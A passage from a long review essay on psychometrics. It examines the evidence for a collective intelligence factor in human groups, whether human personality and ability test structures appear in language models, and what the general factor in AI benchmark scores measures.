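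The first factor accounted for an average of 43 percent of the variation. In the chat groups it accounted for 42 percent, even though their tasks were essentially unrelated. Those groups took only three tasks, and the first component of three tasks always accounts for at least a third of the variation.

The review also calculates the average variance extracted, which is the average of the squared loadings. It was 30 percent for c, well below the 50 percent that some methodologists recommend. But it was also 30 percent for an ordinary intelligence test that 85 people took individually in one of the studies, even though a single factor fitted that test very well. So if a low figure counts against c, it also counts against g.

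Three further results bear directly on whether c is separate from the members' IQs and whether it is useful.

| Correlation between | Samples | Groups | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and tasks outside the battery | 8 | 857 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Members' average IQ and tasks outside the battery | 5 | 366 | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Members' average IQ and c | 5 | 345 | 0.19 | not reported |

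Rowe et al. warn against concluding that c is nearly independent of IQ and a much better predictor than IQ, although it looks that way at first. The details support their warning.

The 0.19 is a plain average of five correlations. The three from Woolley's team average 0.10, and the two from other researchers average 0.32. The five exclude Bates and Gupta's samples, which show by far the strongest link.

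### How one ability can look like two

A low correlation between c and IQ doesn't prove that they are different abilities, partly because individuals and groups usually take different tests. Anna's scores in matrices and memory for digits would both depend on her general ability, but the two tests correlate only 0.48 across people in the earlier example. If individuals took the matrices test and groups took the memory test, the difference between the tests would lower the correlation between their scores, even if working in a group had no effect.

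Averaging the members' IQs may also be the wrong way to combine them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) makes this point about teams of language models, using a classification by the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a compensatory task, such as estimating a weight, the group's answer is an average of the members' answers. In a disjunctive task, such as a puzzle, the best member determines the result. If random groups of three always did as well as their best member, their scores would correlate only about 0.77 with the members' average ability, so the average would explain 59 percent of the differences between the groups' scores. The members' abilities would explain the rest too, but a researcher who used only the average might attribute it to the group.

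Errors in the individual scores weaken the correlation further. Averaging three people's scores cancels out much of the error, but in randomly formed groups it shrinks the real differences between groups just as much, so the average is no more reliable than one person's score.

The participants may also be too similar in IQ. Random groups of three from the general population have average IQs with a standard deviation of 15 / √3, or 8.7 points. Suppose each point of average IQ adds one point to a group's score, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of 15. IQ and group score will then correlate at 0.50. If the participants come from a selective university and their IQs vary only half as much, the correlation drops to 0.28, although each point of average IQ still adds one point to a group's score.

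With few groups, researchers can easily mistake a weak result for no relationship. In Study 1 of the 2010 paper, which had 40 groups, the correlation between c and average IQ was 0.19 and not significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.47. Only four of the 19 samples in the review had the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26.

None of this fully explains the 2010 results. Going by the loadings in Study 1, a total score on the five tasks would correlate about 0.82 with the factor behind them. If the members' average ability completely determined that factor, the observed correlation would be as low as 0.19 only if the individual test correlated about 0.23 with that ability. The test was 18 items from a well-established matrix test, which surely measures reasoning better than that. The most intelligent member's score did not predict c well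 either, so using the average doesn't explain the low correlation. The groups in Study 1 probably differed in something besides their members' reasoning ability.

The part of the group factor that IQ doesn't explain might still come from the members, since an IQ test doesn't measure qualities such as typing speed. Bates and Gupta's results are therefore easier to reconcile with the 2010 results than they seem. The members' IQs explain most of what the scores have in common when groups take tests that resemble an IQ test. They explain much less when groups do a mixture of other tasks, but then there is also less reason to call the factor intelligence.

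### Predicting results outside the battery

Whatever c measures, it could still be useful if it predicts how groups will perform. The estimated correlation of 0.26 suggests that it does, but the nine results behind that estimate range from −0.15 to 0.58, and about 86 percent of the variation between them is beyond what chance would produce. A rough calculation from this spread puts the correlation between c and performance on a new kind of task anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7, so we can't assume that c would predict a particular team's work.

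The outside tasks had little in common. They included a game of checkers, a building design, a class presentation and improvement over a series of exams. Woolley's team produced all but one of the results. The exception was 0.10, from 29 groups that ranked equipment for surviving on the moon.

Some of the individual figures are also doubtful. The highest, 0.58, is the square root of a measure of fit from a model that also accounted for group size, so it may not be comparable with the others. Without it, the plain average falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The lowest, −0.15, comes from 248 teams in the video game League of Legends and concerns how much they learned from their errors over six months. *Collective Intelligence Outperforms Individual Talent* (2025) cites the same line of research for the opposite conclusion, that c predicted how well these teams competed. Both can be true, since a team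 that is already good may have less to learn. But if the reviewers had used competitive performance instead, this sample, the largest in the review, would have raised their estimate.

The near-zero result for IQ has even weaker support. Two of the six correlations, −0.02 and −0.21, come from a single sample of business students. For the second, the researchers had removed the improvement that individuals made on their own and measured only what remained, and it would be surprising if individual intelligence predicted that. The other four correlations average 0.16. Three earlier meta-analyses, which together cover far more research on group performance, give a combined figure of 0.28, about the same as the estimate for c.

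The comparison also favours c when one member does most of the work. That person will shape both the group's score on the battery and its result on the outside task, but the average IQ gives every member equal weight. A fairer comparison would weight each member's IQ by how much they contribute, but this requires a record of who did what.

In the 2010 data, c predicted more than IQ could. Adjusting for the members' average IQ lowered c's correlation with the checkers result only from 0.52 to about 0.50. In Study 2, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.26.

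An adjustment like this can mislead if the IQ test measures ability imprecisely. Suppose the battery and the outside task have only the members' true ability in common. That ability correlates 0.8 with the battery score and 0.5 with the outside task, but only 0.6 with a short IQ test. The battery score then correlates 0.40 with the outside task, and still correlates 0.31 after the adjustment for IQ, although the group has no ability of its own. The correlation remains because the adjustment removes only part of the effect of the members' ability. In this example, though, the IQ test correlates 0.48 with the battery score, much more than in the 2010 data, so the 2010 result probably isn't only an error of this kind.

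Barlow and Dennis doubt both explanations. In LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better*, they advise managers that clever members are not enough for a group to perform well, except on tasks that don't require agreement, such as brainstorming. They think performance depends more on what the task requires and how the group communicates. Their own evidence is a correlation of only 0.07 between members' IQ and group results on a complex task, which was to maximise a sweet factory's profits. But results on that task barely correlated with anything else they measured, so the task may just have been a poor measure.

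### Established tests in 29 groups

The 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues best illustrates how much the choice of tests matters. It appears to use the same 29 groups as an unpublished thesis already included in the 2021 review, so it adds detail but no new groups.

Each of the 85 students took a 16-item intelligence test of matrices, verbal reasoning, number and letter series, and rotating shapes before or after the group session. The members' average score correlated 0.69 with the group's matrices score but only 0.24 with its total score on the battery. The total alone might have suggested that group and individual intelligence were nearly separate. It also counted each brainstorming idea as much as a correct answer on another task, so a talkative group could make up for many wrong answers.

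The highest individual score in the group also correlated 0.69 with the group's matrix score. This doesn't show whether groups followed their best member or pooled what they knew, because the average and highest individual scores correlated 0.77 with each other.

None of the three characteristics that had predicted c in 2010 correlated significantly with the total. The correlations were 0.27 for reading emotions, −0.17 for the proportion of women and 0.19 for how unequally members spoke, though the 2010 account predicts a negative figure for the last. With 29 groups, the interval around the 0.27 runs from about −0.11 to 0.58, so the true correlation could easily be as large as the original one. Conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being organised and hardworking, did correlate significantly with the total, at 0.39, and is another quality of the members that an adjustment for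 IQ would miss.

On the moon-survival task, the correlation was about 0.1 for the group's total score and 0.2 for the members' IQs. Neither was significant.

Thirty of the students also shared their marks from group assignments at university. These marks correlated 0.40 with the students' own IQ scores and 0.47 with the scores of their groups in the experiment. Rowe and colleagues conclude that both measures have some merit, and the difference between the correlations is far too small to show which measure is better.

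The 0.47 suggests that a group's score partly measures its individual members. The researchers put the students into groups for the experiment, so most had presumably done their assignments with people outside their experimental group. An ability that belonged only to the experimental group would not predict how its members do in a different group.

A better study would give the same kinds of test to individuals and groups. Imbimbo and colleagues did this in 2020, but with only matrix problems. Each of 550 high-school students solved half the items alone and the other half in one of 110 random groups of five. Combining the students' individual chances of solving an item by majority vote predicted the groups' answers well. The same design with ten varied tasks would show whether any general factor remains after accounting for how well each member does on each task alone.

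### Process and skill

In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered the argument about IQ by comparing several explanations of c at once, using their 22 pooled studies. The group's collaboration process, meaning how its members worked together, was the strongest predictor of c, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's composition. The proportion of women also predicted performance, which the researchers attribute to women's greater social perceptiveness. They report that c also predicted results on a range of outside tasks.

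With more than a thousand groups, this analysis has the statistical power that the smaller studies lack. But its comparison between process and skill may not be fair. Groups take the battery on an online platform that, as Rowe and colleagues mention, can also record in detail how they work. If the process measures come from the same tasks as the scores, the two will be partly related by construction. In a typing task, for instance, a group that types more will look more industrious and also score higher.

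Measuring process and c in the same session favours process, even when no measure counts the same thing twice. Suppose half the variance in c scores comes from the members' skill and half from how well each group is working that day. If a skill test taken beforehand and a process measure taken during the session are each half noise, both will correlate 0.5 with c, so they will look equally important. But if the groups are retested a month later, and how well they work that day is unrelated to how well they worked before, the skill test will still correlate 0.5 with the new c scores, while the original process measure will correlate zero.

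To avoid this, researchers could measure a group's process on some tasks and use it to predict the group's scores on others, preferably on a different day. If process still predicted scores better than individual skill did, a group's way of working would be a lasting characteristic that matters on many tasks, which is close to what c was supposed to be.

A 2008 meta-analysis by Jeffery LePine and colleagues, covering 138 studies, provides independent evidence that teamwork matters. It found a general factor in measures of teamwork processes that correlated 0.27 with team performance, about the same as the figures for c and IQ. However, people who know that a team succeeded may remember its teamwork more kindly, which could bias the ratings.

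Capable people may also be better at dividing up the work and noticing who knows what, so their ability may improve the group's results partly through better process. If so, attributing everything that process predicts to process alone will understate the role of the members.

The case for a real group characteristic seems stronger where the measure can't apply to one person. In an overview for the OECD, Woolley describes research on cognitive style, roughly a person's habitual way of taking in information. Groups with a moderate mix of styles had the highest collective intelligence, and very mixed groups had trouble agreeing on a strategy. An average of the members' scores can't show how mixed a group is, although the mix still depends on who the members are.

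### Teams that include AI

Language models could make these questions easier to study. A researcher can put the same model into hundreds of teams, start each team afresh, and also test the model alone on every task. People would tire long before they produced enough data. However, no published study seems to have given a varied battery to many AI teams and tested whether a general factor remains after accounting for what each model can do alone.

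*Superminds Test* (2026) models its evaluation of whole societies of AI agents on the 2010 work. It treats as established that one factor predicts how groups perform, and that this factor depends more on social sensitivity and interaction than on individual ability. The evidence from human groups doesn't justify that much confidence.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) is the most careful attempt to separate teamwork from ability. Wu, Pappu and colleagues measured 18 single models as teammates, using 240 tasks that covered eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and handling conflict. Each model did every task first alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing went wrong, and then in one where a scripted teammate caused a problem. Only the tasks that a model had solved alone counted towards its score.

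At their default settings, the models scored between 19.1 and 76.6 out of 100. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by as much as 11 points. In one kind of task, the model had to divide resources with a teammate to maximize their combined gain. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best division every time when they worked alone and 84 percent of the time with a cooperative teammate. When the teammate pressed hard and threatened to walk away, they found it 14 percent of the time.

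This is good evidence that solo ability doesn't guarantee good teamwork, but the scoring rule doesn't entirely remove the effect of ability. In a trouble-free team, the weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 64.6 percent on tasks it had already solved alone, possibly because it could barely do them in the first place.

The eight aspects also don't form one general skill. Seven of them tend to rise and fall together across the 18 models, but a model's score on the eighth, handling conflict, has a correlation of about −0.36 with its total on the other seven. The interval is wide with so few models, and it includes zero, but Wu and colleagues also found that more reasoning made models more attentive to their teammates and more likely to give in to them. These scores describe a model's behaviour towards a scripted partner, so any factor in them would be a trait of individual models, whereas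 c is supposed to be a trait of teams.

Studies of whole AI teams mostly show them failing to make full use of their members' ability. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of language models on classic exercises from research on human teamwork, including ranking equipment after a shipwreck. The teams consistently did worse than their most expert member, and telling them who the expert was helped only a little. Human teams typically match their expert once they know who it is. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) proposes a measure of whether a team acts as more than a collection of separate agents, but largely leaves the measure's connection with performance to future work.

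How well teams of people and AI perform depends on the task. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and Gemini 2.5 agents found good solutions to a creative search problem faster than groups of only people or only AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams clearly outperformed mixed ones overall, though not on the easy version of the task. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), finds that results also depend on what researchers compare the mixed groups against. For example, a team might outperform its average member but not its best one.

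*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) uses a design that could help with the original dispute about c. Each leader took a test of fluid intelligence, then led six group puzzles with human teammates and six with AI teammates, in an order that varied between leaders. Because each leader works with different teammates, researchers can estimate how much of a team's success depends on that person. With enough regrouping, they could do the same for every member of a human group. The rest of the group's success would depend on its particular combination of people, and c would have to be found in that remaining part.

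## Whether human test structure appears in language models

Most direct comparisons of test structure in people and language models use personality and attitude questionnaires, not ability tests. Researchers can easily send a questionnaire to a model, and they often have thousands of human answers for comparison. But these questionnaires ask takers to describe themselves and have no right answers, so the findings apply only partly to a test like Anna's. For ability and achievement tests, the closest evidence comes from studies of whether the same items are difficult for people and models.

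### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Many of the questionnaires measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In human samples, answers to the items for one trait tend to rise and fall together, and the five traits are largely separate. The questionnaires also contain reverse-keyed items, so someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted".

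Early chatbots often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, using a 50-item questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. To measure agreement bias, they flipped the scores on reverse-keyed items, so that every item pointed the same way, and subtracted the average for those items from the average for the rest. A test taker who marks 4 out of 5 on both "extraverted" and "introverted" gets 4 − 2 = 2, because the 4 on "introverted" is flipped to 2. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89 percent of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The other two were well outside the normal human range.

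The researchers then gave the models a 60-item questionnaire and told them to answer as 100 different personas. In people, the items sort into five blocks, one for each trait. None of the models produced these blocks.

Their reliability still looked excellent. In one set-up, GPT-4 had an average Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from the number of items and how strongly they correlate, of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for people. The difference showed up only when the researchers fitted a more detailed model, which splits each trait into three narrower ones. The comparative fit index rose from 0.79 to 0.90 for people but fell from 0.78 to 0.55 for GPT-4. Items can therefore correlate strongly enough on average to give a high alpha without grouping in the way the theory predicts.

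Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, gave two questionnaires, one on six personality traits and one on dark traits such as psychopathy, to 365 people and to three OpenAI models, with about 400 runs per model. One model gave the same answer to some items in every run, so the researchers couldn't analyse its structure. Fitting the expected structure to GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not converge. When the researchers derived the factors from the data instead, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, regardless of trait.

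GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have worried a safety team that looked only at average scores. But its honesty scores correlated +0.41 with its psychopathy scores, compared with −0.57 in people, so the scores probably didn't measure either trait.

However, repeated runs of one model may not differ in the ways people do, so the missing factors are less surprising than they seem.

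### Models that play people

In 2023, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion than Sühr and colleagues. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2023 result as high reliability and validity for a personality test in 8 of 18 models. Serapio-García and colleagues created a sample by putting personas in the prompt. Sühr and colleagues borrowed those personas, so the personas can't explain why the two teams disagreed.

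The two studies used different questionnaires and models. Serapio-García and colleagues used 300 items, or 60 per trait, while the main questionnaire used by Sühr and colleagues had 12 per trait. If the items for a trait correlate 0.2 on average, alpha is 0.75 with 12 items and 0.94 with 60, even though the items are no better. Serapio-García and colleagues also tested Google's PaLM models, which may have been better at simulating a range of people. Sühr and colleagues considered both explanations possible.

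The teams also checked validity differently. Serapio-García and colleagues looked at how total scores for each trait related to other scores, while their critics looked at the individual items. In Peereboom and colleagues' study, GPT-4's honesty totals correlated negatively with its dark-trait totals, as they should, even though its answers to the individual items had no sensible structure, so checking only the totals would have counted in favour of the questionnaire.

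Later work suggests that models have learned a good deal about how human traits go together. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, 14 models received the answers that 272 people had given on one psychological scale and predicted their answers on six others. The correlations between scales followed the same pattern in the predictions as in people's own answers, but were systematically stronger. This is good evidence that models know about human personality, but it leaves open whether they have personalities themselves, since a model could predict a timid person's answers without being timid.

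Two factor structures can score as very similar even when their loadings are in opposite order. Researchers often compare loadings with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in people and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model. The order is reversed, but the coefficient is still (0.48 + 0.49 + 0.48) / 1.49, or about 0.97, because all the loadings are positive and similar in size.

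*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models as survey respondents, therefore compared each coefficient with what chance would produce. On a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work, the models averaged 0.859, compared with a chance average of 0.764, and ten of them did no better than chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the models did reproduce the human structure. This suggests that models can sometimes reproduce human structure, at least when they simulate people. Results on other questionnaires have been worse. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025), none of six models recovered the four styles of humour that one questionnaire measures in people.

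The distinctions that people make were also less clear in the 37 models' answers. On all four questionnaires in the study, the general factor's share of the common variation was higher than in people, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. Like the exaggerated correlations in the prediction study, this suggests that a model playing a person makes that person too consistent.

### Differences between separately trained models

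A set of different models, each answering as itself, is closer to a sample of people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated 56 models as 56 respondents and used reverse-keyed items to separate two possible sources of differences between them, the trait (θ) and response bias (b). Response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

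On a scale from 1 to 5, a test taker with trait θ and bias b should average θ + b on ordinary items and 6 − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. Two people with traits of 4 and 2 and no bias will average 4 and 2 on the ordinary items but 2 and 4 on the reversed ones, so the two averages move in opposite directions. Two models with the same trait of 3 but biases of +1 and −1 will average 4 and 2 on both kinds of item, so the averages move together. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across test takers, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation that comes from trait and bias.

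For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of the variation in people and 84 percent in models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Five models answered every item with the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

Bias also explains why unreliable profiles can look reliable. Meyer and colleagues analysed 29 scales and tasks, including choices between lotteries in which a model might prefer whichever option was labelled B. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated 0.61 on average, which most researchers would interpret as a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the correlation was about zero. Across all 29 scales and tasks, the share of reversed items correlated −0.95 with the models' consistency,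 compared with −0.41 for people.

These results are strong, but the 81 to 90 percent is easy to misread because it is a share of variance. It can be high because the models are very biased or because they barely differ in the trait. Suppose the standard deviation among people is 0.6 for the trait and 0.2 for bias. Bias then accounts for 0.04 / 0.40, or 10 percent, of the variance. If a set of models has the same spread of bias but a standard deviation of only 0.1 for the trait, bias accounts for 0.04 / 0.05, or 80 percent, although the models are no more biased than the people.

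Both explanations probably apply. Most of the 56 were small open models, half of them with no more than 7.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and many were clearly more biased than people. The ten commercial models were much less biased. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on two of the five traits and was about twice as large on two others. Meyer and colleagues add that these models still look worse than people when compared with the average human profile. That comparison seems unfair, because averaging thousands of people cancels their individual biases as well as the noise.

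A larger study supports the idea that models differ little in personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They first adapted the items because the human versions did not describe models well enough. Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the total variation in scores. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

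Training may explain why these traits merge. When Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, the trained versions generally scored higher on socially desirable traits. If some models have had more of this training than others, they will look more agreeable, conscientious and calm together, whereas in people these traits have at least partly separate causes.

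### A general factor that isn't ability

A sample of models can also produce a large general factor that has nothing to do with intelligence. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values, emotion and well-being. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model and looked for what the scores had in common. The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation, the second for 12.0 and the third for 6.8, so the first could be mistaken for g if judged by size alone.

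The researchers named the first component the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations. To test this reading, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, which let them describe an inner life without claiming to have one. A score built from the items on which models disagreed less under this instruction correlated 0.86 with the first component. Some items, such as those on loneliness and impulsivity, correlated negatively with the component, so it isn't just a habit of agreeing with statements.

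Models from the same company could score very differently on the component. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50. One difference in how the two models talk about themselves could explain much of the gap between their scores on the separate questionnaires for empathy, mindfulness and control of emotions. A user who saw only those questionnaires might instead conclude that the models differ in each of these traits.

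The evidence still does not fully support the name. Three raters judged 289 of the items on six properties, including whether an item concerned inner life and whether agreeing with it was socially desirable. The six properties explained only 22 percent of the differences in how strongly items related to the component, and social desirability mattered more than inner life. The method also favours a large first component, because it scored each questionnaire on whatever dimension separated the models most rather than on the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

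### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

A questionnaire score that predicted a model's behaviour would be useful whatever its factor structure. Jung and colleagues tested whether scores predicted behaviour in 17 models, using established scales for sexism, racism and morality. They compared sexism scores with the language of reference letters that the models wrote for men and women. They compared racism scores with whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users, and morality scores with the advice the models gave on everyday dilemmas.

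The scales related to one another much as they do in people. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, for instance, though with only 17 models the 95 percent interval runs from about zero to 0.78. But the scores had at best a weak positive relation to behaviour, and for sexism and racism the relation was negative, so models that gave less sexist answers tended to write more sexist letters.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This seems plausible, and it would explain why the scales agreed with one another, since a cautious model would give the approved answer on all of them. The behavioural measures are also questionable. The letters were scored by counting words linked to gender stereotypes, but calling a woman warm may not show sexism to the same degree as the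 views on the questionnaire. With only one task for each scale, researchers can't tell a poor task from a poor scale.

The scores also depended on details that should not matter. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism items. Rewording changed most models' answers much less, and they were about as consistent as people's.

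Writing new items for models may not fix the mismatch. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between answers and behaviour even for a questionnaire designed for language models.

### Whether people and models find the same items hard

Items on an ability test have right answers, so a comparison of people and models can begin with the share of takers who solve each item, which is simpler than comparing factors. If people and models fail for the same reasons, models should also miss the items that most people miss.

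*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* reports success rates on each item of a 22-item chemistry test, which 931 high-school students took and six chatbots took 20 times each. Students solved an average of 71 percent of the items and chatbots 76 percent, but the two groups' success rates correlate at about −0.07 across the items.

| Chemistry item | Students correct (%) | Chatbots correct (%) |
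|---|---|---|
| 19 | 37 | 80 |
| 16 | 43 | 92 |
| 20 | 55 | 100 |
| 22 | 66 | 24 |
| 15 | 78 | 37 |
| 6 | 92 | 48 |

With 22 items, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.36, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely on this test. The study's stricter method flagged 10 of the 22 items for differential item functioning, and 10 of 40 items on a university entrance exam in mathematics.

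The result may not hold for current models. Half the chatbots dated from 2024, and each received the whole test as a single file with figures and formulas. Some of the items the chatbots missed may have been hard to read rather than hard to solve.

Other tests show much closer agreement. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a study in which GPT-3.5 put items in nearly the same order of difficulty as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the difficulty values were badly off, with a typical error of 1.9 on items that ranged from −2 to 2. An error of that size could make an item that half of people solve look like one that 87 percent solve. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also describe a study of 1,031 items from a national exam in Brazil, in which ten models made the items look easier than they were. They conclude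 from their review that agreement on order varies widely between subjects and tests.

A strong model's answers give little information about which items are harder, because it gets nearly everything right. If it misses one matrix out of 30, the other 29 are tied. Researchers who want to replace human trials of new items therefore ask models to imitate weaker test takers. Zhou and colleagues used 15 problems on subtracting fractions that 536 pupils had solved. They first told Gemini 3.0 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning on, only to predict a typical pupil's answers. The resulting item difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the real ones. They then gave it profiles of pupils who had mastered only some of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86 when they chose the skills by coin toss, and to 0.90 when the profiles matched the real pupils.

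This was the largest improvement among the eight set-ups tested, and part of it comes from the profiles. If each skill has a 50 percent chance of being on a pupil's list, half the simulated pupils have the skill for an item that needs one, and an eighth have all the skills for an item that needs three. Any test-taker that follows the profiles will do worse on the second item. Gemini still had to work out which skills each problem needed, which takes some understanding of the problems. But the result doesn't show that Gemini itself has trouble with the same fraction problems as a 12-year-old.

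Language models have trouble simulating weak test takers in other areas too. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people with simulated takers on items about digital skills with computers and mobile devices. On the computer items, people chose the lowest of the four answer categories 21.5 percent of the time, and simulated takers chose it 0.18 percent of the time. About 14 percent of people gave the lowest answer to every item, but none of the simulated takers did. Both sets of responses mostly pointed to the same items for review, but a test developer who relied on the simulated ones would have written only harder items, when people also needed easier ones.

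### What carries over to ability tests

Evidence against a human personality structure in models is only weak evidence against a human ability structure, because the Pinocchio dimension and the pressure to give socially desirable answers should matter much less on a test of reasoning. Whatever leads a model to answer that it has no feelings should have little effect on its answer to a question such as how many pencils are in 36 boxes of 47.

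Response bias does carry over to language models, but as a preference for certain answer positions. Suppose a model solves half of Anna's 30 matrices and always picks the third option when it is stuck. If the third option is correct on 40 percent of the items, the model will score about 21. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the eight positions, it will score about 17. When several tests put too many correct answers in the same position, models that favor that position will score higher on all of them, and the scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to ability. Spreading the correct answers evenly reduces this effect, just as reverse-keyed items reduce the effect of a tendency to agree with every statement on a questionnaire.

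The chemistry results also show that a student and a chatbot with the same total score, such as 16 of the 22 items, can have mostly different weaknesses. A teacher can use a student's total to guess which topics need more work, because items that are hard for one student tend to be hard for others. The same guess about the chatbot could easily be wrong, and the teacher couldn't tell from its total.

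Researchers also need to find out what a general factor in models' ability scores represents before they name it. Plisiecki and colleagues' first component explained 47 percent of the variance, but that figure would have been the same if they had called the component emotional intelligence. They could interpret it only by comparing the items that depended on it most with those that depended on it least, and by varying the instructions to see what changed.

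## What the general factor in AI benchmark scores measures

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This pattern, called a positive manifold, is stronger than the one Spearman found among schoolchildren, so factor analysis of the scores produces a large general factor. What the factor measures is less clear, because models differ in size, age and training, and any of these could raise all of a model's scores.

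### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and had between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors fitted the scores better than one. Comprehension accounted for 33 percent of the variation, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) for 31 percent and reasoning for 17 percent.

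Twenty-nine models are very few for 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 where analysts usually want at least 0.90. But a single ability doesn't easily explain why models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Training a model to answer questions moves it away from continuing ordinary text, so a battery that includes raw text prediction will tend to show a weaker general factor than one made up only of questions.

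Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation. They had expected four narrower abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to appear beneath this factor, but found only one, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge. Nine of the 12 tests consisted of items from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, so their shared source and format may have raised the correlations.

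Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. It might be achievement, meaning what a taker has already learned. They expect a test of intelligence to pose new problems, but a model may have met similar problems in its training text, and models often fail to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. The battery also had no matrix or spatial tests, and its measures of fluid reasoning were weak. The paper leaves the question open, although Krakauer describes it as deciding in favour of achievement. The positive correlations among the tests don't show which it is, since school grades also correlate with one another.

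### One factor in newer models

Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026 and found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks, with the first component accounting for 79 percent of the variation. The two results aren't independent, because both sets of scores came from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, at different levels of reasoning effort.

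Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. They did not form a factor of their own, though a buyer might expect them to measure something that academic questions miss. Zhu then tried to predict each benchmark from the other eleven. With linear methods, three factors predicted the work benchmarks slightly better than one, reducing squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. With methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted them better than three. The scores therefore seem to contain a little more than one dimension, but not a separate ability for professional work.

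The number of factors researchers find also depends on their rule for keeping them. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used more permissive rules and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

A single dimension also dominates within one difficult exam. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson analysed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test with subjects from mathematics to the humanities. A question's subject explained only 3.5 percent of the main differences in which models got it right. They also report that a general factor accounts for 99.8 percent of what the questions have in common, but that figure is much less informative because its formula uses loadings from a model that already assumes one factor. With 428 questions, the formula would give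 97.7 percent even if every loading were only 0.3.

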